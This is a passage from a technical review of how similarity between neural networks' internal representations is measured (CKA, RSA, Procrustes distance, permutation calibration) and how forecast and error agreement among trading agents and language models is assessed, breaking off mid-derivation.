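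The theorem also covers some agents that disagree. Multiplying a forecast by −1 is a linear map, so two minimal agents with exactly opposite forecasts are weakly aligned at the output, and their units must match as well. But the theorem doesn't apply to two agents just because they disagree as much as some other pair. Their outputs must be linearly related, which an average distance between forecasts can't establish.

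*Identifiability theory* studies when a model's outputs determine its internal workings. A related result from this field applies to many models that assign probabilities to outcomes. If two such models give equal likelihoods to the data, and the data are diverse enough, their representations are equal up to a linear map. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that practical models rarely have exactly equal likelihoods.

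In Yamins and Nayebi's version of the theorem for small errors, an error at the output can grow by some factor at each step back through the network, and the guarantee depends on the square of the resulting error. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and two units match if their agreement is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the output error is 0.02 and triples at each step, at least 71% of the units match three layers back. Six layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. These values are only illustrative, because Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the growth factors for standard networks. Until someone does, we can't use the theorem to work out how closely two deep networks must agree in their forecasts before their encodings have to match.

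### Large networks with spare capacity

The two sets of results are compatible. Braun and colleagues and Theiss and colleagues find that the encoding can vary most in networks with spare features, and Yamins and Nayebi assume there are no spare features. All three find that removing them restricts the encoding.

They also define similar encodings differently. Suppose one network has the two units max(0, x1) and max(0, x2), and another has nine copies of the first unit and one of the second. Yamins and Nayebi count repeated units once, so the networks are strongly aligned, but their similarity matrices are quite different. For the signals (1, 0) and (1, 1), the score is about 0.71 in the first network and 0.95 in the second. Yamins and Nayebi accept that redundant features can make the similarity matrices of equivalent networks differ arbitrarily. Drawing on Theiss and colleagues' work, they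 split each matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it does not, and propose ways to remove the remainder.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take the view that a measure of similarity should ignore any change that leaves a model's outputs unchanged. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what a network computes now, but for a market it could miss an important difference. Such a measure would treat A and C as the same, even though only A could learn to forecast x1 − x2 by adjusting its readout.

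The small agents also show why a harder task isn't enough by itself to settle the encoding. If the agents had to forecast x1 − x2 as well as x1 + x2, C would fail, but every member of the family with a nonzero k would still succeed. Their similarity scores for (2, 1) and (1, 2) would still range from just under 1 to almost −1. Requiring the smallest possible weights as well would fix the score at 0.8. Theiss and colleagues argue more broadly that if developers build larger networks for harder tasks, the number of possible encodings need not fall, so task difficulty alone can't explain why trained networks resemble one another.

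For a large, redundant network, Theiss and colleagues' theory predicts that similarity matrices could vary widely between networks that compute the same function, unless training favours small weights. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that a linear map would still find whatever units the task requires, once both networks are weakly aligned at neighbouring layers. It also predicts that, among high-performing networks, linear maps track behaviour better than raw similarity matrices. An earlier comparison found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi note that it included many networks with random weights and poor performance. The prediction still needs a direct test.

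Much depends on how redundant trained networks are. Yamins and Nayebi think these networks often use a moderate or high share of their units. They point out that larger language models continue to make better predictions when given more data and computing power, which suggests that the models use the extra capacity. This is fairly weak evidence, since a network can benefit from some of its new units while the rest are redundant. They suggest more direct tests, such as removing units or retraining the network with narrower layers to see when performance drops.

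Some experiments support convergence. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers that started from different random weights. At each layer, the networks were close to weakly aligned before the nonlinear step and much less so after it, but the alignment recovered at the next layer. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the internal dynamics of recurrent networks more similar, even as their weights grew further apart. Both results suggest that the encodings of trained networks vary much less than the theory permits.

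### Shared training data and shared tasks

Theory can't predict how alike two separately trained networks will be. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, noted that many researchers had documented similarities between models' representations but few had looked for the causes. They investigated two possible causes, overlap in training data and overlap in training tasks.

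In the linear theory, the training data and the task affect different parts of the encoding. The training data determine which parts of the signal a model observes. If one trading agent learned from years that included a credit crisis and another did not, only the first had data that could lead it to respond to x3. The task determines which parts are relevant. Agents that have to forecast both the sum and the difference must all keep both, whereas agents that forecast only the sum can differ in whether they keep the difference. We therefore expect overlap in either training data or tasks to make encodings more similar on average, though not in every case.

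The published version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), by Vu, Li and colleagues, fits this expectation. The experiments covered vision models, language models and image-generating diffusion models, from small classifiers to large language models. Vu and colleagues found that overlap in data and overlap in tasks were both "positively associated" with similar representations in many of their settings, though neither guaranteed similarity. The pattern was clear for models that classify images or text, but weaker for models that generate language.

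The weaker result for language generation is especially relevant to trading agents built on language models. Two firms that train such agents on the same market history for the same task have probably made the agents' encodings more alike, but it is uncertain how much. Overlap in training data also does not mean that the agents share signals when they trade. They could have been trained on the same ten years of prices but now receive different news services, or have been trained on different markets but now receive the same feed.

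## Shared representations: measuring them when the inputs are also shared

Researchers have to measure how alike two agents' encodings are because theory can't settle it. They give both agents the same test inputs, called *probe inputs*, record the features each agent computes, and reduce the two sets of features to a single score. The score should ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order of the features, but researchers disagree about which differences matter. Sharing the inputs can also make two encodings look alike when the agents have little else in common.

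### Distances between features

The most direct measure is the representation distance that Qiu and Han use. For n probe inputs S₁ to Sₙ with equal weight, the distance between agents A and B is

d(A, B) = √[ (1/n) Σ |h_A(Sₜ) − h_B(Sₜ)|² ],

where |·| is the length of a vector and the sum runs over the inputs. Take the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared gaps between A's features and B's are 9, 9, 17 and 17, which average 13, so the distance is about 3.6. There is no such distance between A and C, because A has two features and C has one.

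A more serious problem arises when we rotate A's features by a quarter turn. The resulting agent, F, has features (x2, −x1) and readout (1, −1). F makes the same forecast as A, x2 + x1, yet its representation distance from A is about 1.4, which is large because A's feature vectors all have length 1 on these inputs.

F also learns exactly as A does. After each forecast, Qiu and Han's agents add η · e · h(S) to their readout, where η is the learning rate and e is the error. The forecast for any other state S′ therefore changes by

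η · e · (h(S) · h(S′)).

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it leaves h(S) · h(S′) unchanged. If A and F have the same learning rate and see the same outcomes, their forecasts will stay identical as long as only their readouts adapt. The representation distance between them then reflects no difference that could affect a market.

Qiu and Han recognise part of this problem and, in an appendix, define an aligned distance, the smallest distance over all reorderings of one agent's features. Reordering doesn't help with A and F, however, because swapping F's features gives (−x1, x2), which is still about 1.4 from A.

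How much this matters in their simulations depends on the function φ. With ReLU, rotating the matrix W doesn't generally rotate the features, so few pairs of agents would differ by a pure rotation, and reordering the features removes the main ambiguity. With a function such as tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, reversing the signs in one row of W reverses the sign of one feature, and reordering can't undo that. Qiu and Han also plan a linear version of their model as a control, with h(S) = WS. Every rotation is possible there, so some of the diversity measured in a varied population could come from agents whose features differ only by a rotation.

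A standard remedy is the *orthogonal Procrustes distance*, which the survey by Klabunde and colleagues includes. It is the smallest distance over all rotations and reflections, including reorderings of the features. With this measure, the distance between A and F falls to zero, and that between A and B falls from 3.6 to 2.3. The measure can also compare agents with different numbers of features.

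### Comparing similarity matrices

Other measures avoid lining up the features at all. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brains with one another and with computer models. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, it describes a representation by the distances between the responses to different stimuli. In a common version, the score is

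RSA = correlation between |h_A(Sₛ) − h_A(Sₜ)| and |h_B(Sₛ) − h_B(Sₜ)|,

taken over all pairs of inputs. Four inputs make six pairs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, lie 1.4 apart in A's features, 6 apart in B's and 0 apart in C's. Researchers can substitute other distances or other kinds of correlation, and their choice affects which differences RSA ignores.

The most widely used measure for neural networks is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Let X be a table of one agent's features, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and let Y be the same table for the other agent. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

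CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator multiplies each feature of one agent by each feature of the other, adds up the products over the inputs, and then squares and sums these totals. The denominator scales the result so that identical encodings score 1.

On the four inputs, C's feature is 1, −1, 1, −1, and A's features are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, −1. C's feature has a dot product of 2 with each of A's, so the numerator is 2² + 2² = 8. The denominator is the product of √8 for A and 4 for C, so the score for A and C is 8 / (4√8), or about 0.71.

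Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two agents' similarity matrices. CKA therefore measures how closely the two matrices match, apart from their overall scale.

| Pair | Forecasts | Representation distance | Distance after best rotation | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | Identical | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | Identical | 3.61 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
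| A and C | Identical | None | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B and C | Identical | None | 3.00 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| A and D | Opposite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A, B and C make identical forecasts, but the CKA between them ranges from 0.11 to 0.78. It is 1 between A and D, whose forecasts are opposite. B and C score lowest because 90% of the variance in B's features comes from the difference x1 − x2, which C's features leave out. Their RSA score is even negative, because inputs that are 6 apart in B's features have identical features in C, while the inputs closest together in B's features are as far apart as any in C's.

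### Which differences a measure should ignore

CKA and this version of RSA give the same scores if an agent reorders, rotates or reflects its features, adds a constant to any of them, or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Stretching some features more than others does change the scores, and this is how A differs from B.

Some earlier measures also ignore stretching. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sums of one agent's features that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. A and B get a perfect score because each agent's features are weighted sums of the other's. When CCA averages over the features of the agent with fewer features, C also gets a perfect score with either A or B, although C has lost the difference between x1 and x2.

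Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons not to ignore stretching. First, a measure that ignores it gives every pair of agents the same score if they have at least as many features as probe inputs and none of the features is redundant on those inputs. With 1,000 inputs, any two agents with 1,000 such features would match perfectly. Second, stretching affects how a network learns. They also found that CKA could reliably match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, while CCA could not.

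The small agents show how encodings affect learning. Suppose the next signal is (1, −1). A, B and C all forecast zero for it, so they make the same error e. A single update to the readout moves A's forecast for that signal by 2ηe and B's by 36ηe, but leaves C's unchanged. The three agents had always agreed before this update, and they now disagree only because their encodings differ.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that, for representations in general, the debate about similarity measures is almost entirely about which changes to ignore, because researchers have no external criterion for a good score. For agents that retrain only their readouts, the learning rule provides one. The entries of the similarity matrix determine how much a correction in one state changes the forecast in another, so two agents with the same matrix, learning rate and current forecasts will go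 on making the same forecasts. CKA doesn't quite meet this criterion, because it ignores scale. An agent that doubled all its features and halved its readout would make the same forecasts at first, but each correction would then be four times as large.

A single symmetric score also can't show which agent has left something out. Kornblith and colleagues describe a simple alternative, predicting one agent's features from the other's by linear regression. A's features predict all the variance in C's, but C's predict only 50% of the variance in A's and 10% in B's. This asymmetry is more informative about shared omissions than a CKA of 0.71.

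### How shared inputs raise the score

Similar inputs produce similar features in almost any network. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will usually have similar features after one layer, whatever its weights, and so will two quiet trading days. The similarity matrices of two agents may therefore match only because both resemble the similarity matrix of the inputs.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with 20 photographs and the first layer of an image-recognition network. They made two random networks by adding a large amount of independent noise to every weight of a trained one. By CKA, these two networks were more similar (0.99) than the original trained network and a copy trained further on similar photographs (0.95).

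Their correction removes the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs explain:

1. Compute the similarity matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, and the similarity matrix K of each network's features.
2. For each network, find the number α that makes αK₀ as close as possible to K, by least squares over all pairs of inputs.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K and keep the remainder.
4. Adjust each remainder so that it is a valid similarity matrix again, by removing its negative components and rescaling it. Then compute CKA from the two results.

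After this correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the related networks 0.72, which is the order we'd expect.

Other tests gave mixed results. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text, and expected it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the languages was −0.36, the opposite of what they expected, and the correction raised it to 0.92. They also checked whether networks with similar features had similar accuracy on distorted photographs. That correlation was weak, and the correction barely changed it, from 0.139 to 0.145.

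The correction worked best in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared each of 50 networks trained on small photographs with one trained on a larger collection, and counted the pairs that scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none or 28% of the related pairs did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made, while all of them did with the corrected version. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% did with either version.

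### What the correction assumes and what it removes

The regression assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to each matrix, so doubling the similarity of two inputs doubles its contribution to the similarity of their features. To check this, Cui and colleagues added higher powers of the input similarity to the regression. This hardly improved the fit, except for a slight gain in the deepest layers. The result is reassuring for early layers, but it tests only one way the assumption could fail. Cui and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to simply subtract the effect of the inputs in deeper layers.

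The result also depends on how the researcher measures input similarity. The choice is fairly natural for photographs because pixels all share one scale. But a trading signal might combine prices, volumes and volatility, and recording volume in shares rather than thousands of shares would make volume dominate K₀.

Even when the assumption holds, the regression can remove structure that the agents share. Agent A passes on its inputs unchanged, so its similarity matrix is K₀ and the remainder is zero. If another agent did the same, the two would have identical encodings, but the regression would leave nothing to compare.

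A subtler loss occurs with B and C, which both encode the sum x1 + x2. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the remainder is −8 in B's matrix and 1 in C's. For (1, 0) and (0, −1), it is 8 in B's and −1 in C's. Every nonzero entry has opposite signs in the two matrices, so the agents now look like opposites. This happens because the regression attributes the sum to the inputs, leaving only how the agents treat the difference x1 − x2, which B exaggerates and C ignores.

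Two agents like C, however, would still match exactly after the subtraction, because both depart from the inputs in the same way. The corrected score therefore responds to what agents jointly exaggerate or leave out. It suits Qiu and Han's concern about common blind spots well, but it is a poor measure of how alike two agents are overall. If two traders respond alike to a shock, the effect on the market is the same whether their encodings are alike because of their training or the data. It seems best to report both scores.

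### How size raises the score, and how shuffling corrects it

A high score can also arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that larger networks get higher scores even when their features are unrelated.

Width and depth can both raise similarity scores by chance. Width is the number of features. If two agents each have d features of independent random noise, measured on n inputs, their expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). For 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.09 with 100 features and 0.8 with 4,000. The features of real networks are correlated with one another, which usually makes the effect smaller, but it still raises the scores of wide networks more. Depth matters because researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144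 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so a high score by chance is much more likely.

Gröger and colleagues' correction, *permutation calibration*, estimates how high a score chance alone would produce. It keeps one agent's features in place and shuffles the other's, so that one agent's features for Monday might sit beside the other's for the following Thursday. It then recomputes the score and repeats this a few hundred times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of these scores, with the real score included among them. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is

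(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and otherwise it is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1. If researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, they must also take the best match after every shuffle, using the same shuffle for all layers.

In simulations with unrelated random features, the calibrated scores stayed at zero regardless of width or depth. But the method can fail to detect a real relationship if there are too few inputs. In the example, 16 of the 24 possible orderings of the four inputs give A and C a score of 0.71, so calibration would reduce their score to zero, even though C's feature is the sum of A's.

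Calibration doesn't remove the effect of shared inputs. When the features of the two random image networks are correctly paired, their similarity matrices match because both resemble the photographs' own matrix. Shuffling one matrix destroys this match, as it would any other. With enough photographs, the shuffled scores would be much lower than 0.99, so the calibrated score would still be high. Calibration tests whether two sets of features are related at all, and these are related through the photographs. Gröger and colleagues treat shared inputs as a separate problem and cite Cui and colleagues' regression as one way to deal with it. Random networks are another possible baseline, including for language models.

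The method's guarantee assumes that, if the agents were unrelated, every shuffle would be as likely as the real order. Market data break this assumption because volatile days come in runs. Gröger and colleagues note that shuffles of grouped data must keep the groups intact. For a market, that could mean moving whole weeks or months together.

### What remains of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

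Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this were fully true, highly capable trading agents would move towards a common representation no matter how differently their developers had built them.

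Much of the original evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, the test finds the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's features and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's features, then calculates the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

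*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this is too strong. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles for neighbours, so two models will give it the same ones. In a large collection, its nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still far above chance but hardly amounts to a shared representation. Agreement remained stable when they widened the neighbourhood to the nearest 1% of items, which suggests that the models' representations match at the level of broad categories. They also found that the benefit of a stronger language model levels off among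 recent models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the contrast between local and overall structure. Measures of shared neighbours depend only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper therefore introduces an overall measure that compares only which items are linked. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure showed as clear a trend as shared neighbours did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

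They then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a lenient setting, where a 10% difference in length reduced the credit to 91%, the scores kept 83% to 86% of their value. At a stricter setting, where the same difference reduced the credit to 39%, the scores kept 35% to 39%. The scores were bound to fall somewhat, but the tendency for more capable models to agree more also faded as the setting became stricter.

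You and colleagues used the same small collection of 1,024 items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to their findings too. The links that connect a sparse collection may mostly reflect broad categories. The evidence still supports the part of the hypothesis that says capable models increasingly agree about which things belong together, at least at a coarse level, but it doesn't support a common geometry.

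It's unclear what this implies for trading agents, because these studies compared vision models with language models, whereas trading agents often process the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind did hold up in larger collections, so the studies may understate how alike trading agents are. But agreement about neighbours wouldn't make two agents learn alike. How much a correction spreads from one state to another depends on the size of each entry in the similarity matrix, and models seem to converge much less on those sizes.

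### The choice of probe inputs

The choice of probe inputs, like the choice of reference distribution, can hide a difference in encoding. On the four inputs in the example, x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, and B and C score 0.11. If the inputs came from a market where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, B and C would score about 0.90.

The same thing happens with large models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 language models on four sets of probe inputs: general text, two kinds of mathematics problem, and questions that test truthfulness. On general text, CKA ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. Models from the same family tended to be more alike, but the lowest score was between two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Scores on one of the mathematics sets agreed relatively poorly with scores on general text, so two models that look alike on general text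 may look less alike on mathematics problems.

The choice of dataset may affect measured similarity more than the choice of measure. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested a claim that image networks become more alike when they are robust to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. Several measures gave similar results on any given dataset, but the claim held on only some datasets. On one large set of photographs, the networks' features were more alike where their predictions disagreed than where they agreed. High similarity on a set of inputs is therefore weak evidence that two agents will make the same forecasts for those inputs.

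*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) cites evidence that the training objective strongly influences whether models with similar representations on one dataset also have similar representations on another. For trading agents, the gap between similarity scores from ordinary days and from a crisis may therefore differ between types of agent.

### Features that dominate the score

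Even with well-chosen inputs, these measures give most weight to whatever varies most in the features, which may not be what matters most to the agent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two yes-or-no tasks from the same inputs, an easy one that a weighted sum could solve and a hard one. The network got both right on new data. Yet in its last layer before the output, the answer to the easy task explained over 50% of the variance, and the answer to the hard one only about 5%.

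This imbalance distorted comparisons between networks. According to RSA, a network that had learned both tasks was very similar to one that had learned only the easy task and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. In another comparison, networks that had all learned the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks that had learned only easy tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for the imbalance. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard task first reduced the imbalance. There are also several ways to compute a hard feature that no linear map can convert into one another, as with the six solutions that Theiss and colleagues found for a small nonlinear task. These measures may therefore detect little similarity between networks that solve the same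 hard problem.

A similar imbalance could hide an important difference between trading agents. Suppose x3 again measures stress in credit markets, and that x1, x2 and x3 are independent and vary equally. One agent has features 3x1 and x2, and the other has 3x1 and x3. Their CKA is about 0.99, because x1 accounts for 90% of the variance in each. But only the second agent can respond to a credit crisis, and if its readout weight on x3 is large enough, that response could dominate its forecast. Neither calibration nor a larger sample would reveal this difference, because the two representations really do share most of their variance.

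A more direct check is to try to predict x3 from each agent's features. This would work perfectly for the second agent and fail completely for the first, despite their score of 0.99. But researchers can only find a blind spot this way if they think to test for it.

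## Forecast disagreement: measuring it, and what it reveals about representations

A researcher needs access to two agents' internal workings to compare their features, and trading firms and AI companies often keep those workings private. Forecasts are easier to obtain, and the researcher can compare them without rotating or reordering them first. The researcher must still decide how to measure disagreement, because two agents can be identical by one measure and very different by another.

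### Distance and correlation between forecasts

Forecast distance, the root-mean-square difference between two agents' forecasts, combines three kinds of difference. If the agents' forecasts have averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and a correlation of ρ, then

distance² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − ρ).

*Forecast correlation*, which Qiu and Han also plan to track, is ρ alone. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each has a variance of 1. Two traders with C's single feature, x1 + x2, and readouts of 1 and 2 have a forecast correlation of 1 and a forecast distance of about 1.4. Two cautious traders whose forecasts are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.1 have a correlation of 0 but a distance of about 0.14, a tenth of the first pair's.

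A natural measure of a group's disagreement in a single state is the variance of its agents' forecasts. The average squared difference over all pairs of agents is exactly twice this variance. For example, when three traders forecast 1, 2 and 4, the variance is about 2.3 and the average squared difference is about 4.7.

### Agreement between actions

The simplest measure of agreement between two agents' actions is the share of states in which they do the same thing, but it can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two answers, and another that assigns 0.51 and 0.49. They choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same. A model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.99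 chooses the same answer as one that gives it 0.51, despite being much more confident.

For traders, it also matters whether the "action" is a position or an order. In Qiu and Han's model, a trader's target position is

(r + kD) / (v + k),

where r is its forecast, D is its current position, k is the cost of changing position, and v is its aversion to risk multiplied by the variance it perceives in returns. Suppose k and v are both 1. A trader who holds 4 shares and forecasts 0 aims for 2 shares, and so does a trader who holds none and forecasts 4. Their positions now match exactly, but one sold two shares and the other bought two.

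Qiu and Han therefore measure orders separately. Their *order-flow concentration* is the size of the net order divided by the total size of all orders. It is 0 for these two traders and would be 1 if both had bought. Prices in the model respond to net orders, so this measure is closer to the effect on the market than a correlation between positions is.

### Agreement on errors

Agents that agree because they are right pose little danger, so many researchers measure how often agents are wrong together. Correlated errors can have a different cause from correlated forecasts. In the earlier model of two experts, both observe X₁₂, and each also observes a part of the outcome that the other doesn't. Their forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 because both use X₁₂, but their errors are independent because each expert misses only what the other saw. If we add a part of equal variance that neither expert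 observes, their forecasts stay the same, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.5 because both miss that part.

Error correlations are hard to interpret when the outcome is uncertain. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models since overtaken by newer ones (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the forecast. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave like one noisy oracle.

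But subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts is enough to make their errors correlate. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters choose probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. So a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself show that the models' forecasts were alike.

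A correlation leaves out the models' averages, which give clearer evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

Some useful disagreement between models remains. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons. In 11 of them, at least one weighted combination of two weaker models matched or beat the best single model. This would be difficult if the two weaker models made nearly the same errors.

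### Correcting for accuracy

Multiple-choice questions make shared errors easier to study because there are several ways to be wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among pairs drawn from 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among pairs drawn from 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

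Goel and colleagues instead use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They build on an earlier measure, *error consistency*, which counts two models as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would agree in this sense on a share a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the questions. The score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

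Their measure, *CAPA* (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, each putting all its probability on one option per question. Both are right on 70 questions, each is right alone on 10, and both are wrong on 10. On 6 of the 10 questions both get wrong, they choose the same answer.

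| Measure | Observed agreement | Expected from independent models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.76 | Not considered | 0.76 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Error consistency | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

CAPA is better for comparing mistakes than for comparing forecasts. If two identical models gave probabilities of 0.5 to both options on every two-option question, their CAPA score would be 0, because independent models would agree just as often. The distance between their forecasts would also be 0, which correctly indicates that they are the same.

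Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architecture and size. In the larger collection of models, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement on errors, and a shared architecture added about 8. Neither factor explains every case. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

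Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, the grades had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Some of that correlation reflects the accuracy of the graded models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Even independent models will fail together on hard questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Both are 80% accurate overall. If their errors are independent within each type of question, they will be right or wrong together on 72.5% of questions, and their error consistency will be 0.14 rather than 0.

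In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data using a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. After accounting for ability and difficulty, the correlations were much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all of them fail looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlations among them shrank to noise. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models all failed. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough statistical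 model of questions and abilities can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the larger and more varied collection, they still found clusters that matched the models' origins, and concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

The same ambiguity would affect a study of traders. If every trader is wrong on the same day, the day may have been unpredictable, or their encodings may all have left out the same thing. We can't tell which from their errors alone. If a trader with a different encoding were reliably right on such days, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot among the others.

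Among the small agents, A, B and C make identical mistakes in every state with three different encodings, while A and D share an encoding but make the same mistake only when x1 and x2 cancel out. These agents are counterexamples to an argument, cited by Goel and colleagues, that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can be used as a proxy for mechanisms. Mistakes are useful evidence about encodings only if trained networks seldom behave like these agents.

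### What an average hides

All these measures average over states or questions. Three pairs of agents show how much can disappear in a forecast distance:

| Pair | Disagreement in 99% of states | Disagreement in the other 1% | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vanishing | 1.005 | 0 | 0.99996 |
| Concentrated | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The vanishing pair's distance is √(0.99 × 1.005²), which differs from 1 by about 0.004%, so no realistic sample could separate it from the constant pair by forecast distance. But if the rare states are market crashes, the agents in the constant pair still disagree in a crash, while those in the vanishing pair make identical forecasts. The agents in the concentrated pair disagree only in a crash.

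Correlation can also mislead as a measure of disagreement. If one agent in the constant pair always forecasts 1 more than the other, their forecasts have a correlation of 1 even though they never agree.

Qiu and Han warn that the average can hide a severe loss of disagreement under stress. A reference distribution that gives crashes half the weight would reveal this loss, because the constant pair's distance would stay at 1 and the vanishing pair's would fall to about 0.71. It is simpler to report crashes separately, where the distance is 1 for the constant pair and 0 for the vanishing pair. Either approach requires crashes in the sample. If crashes make up 1% of states, a random sample of 100 states has a 37% chance of including none.

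### From encodings to forecasts

Representation distance does limit forecast distance, but only together with the readouts. Qiu and Han derive the limit by starting with the difference between two agents' forecasts in one state:

f₁ − f₂ = θ₁ · h₁ − θ₂ · h₂.

Subtracting θ₂ · h₁ and adding it back splits this into a part due to the readouts and a part due to the features:

f₁ − f₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂) · h₁ + θ₂ · (h₁ − h₂).

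The size of a dot product is never more than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

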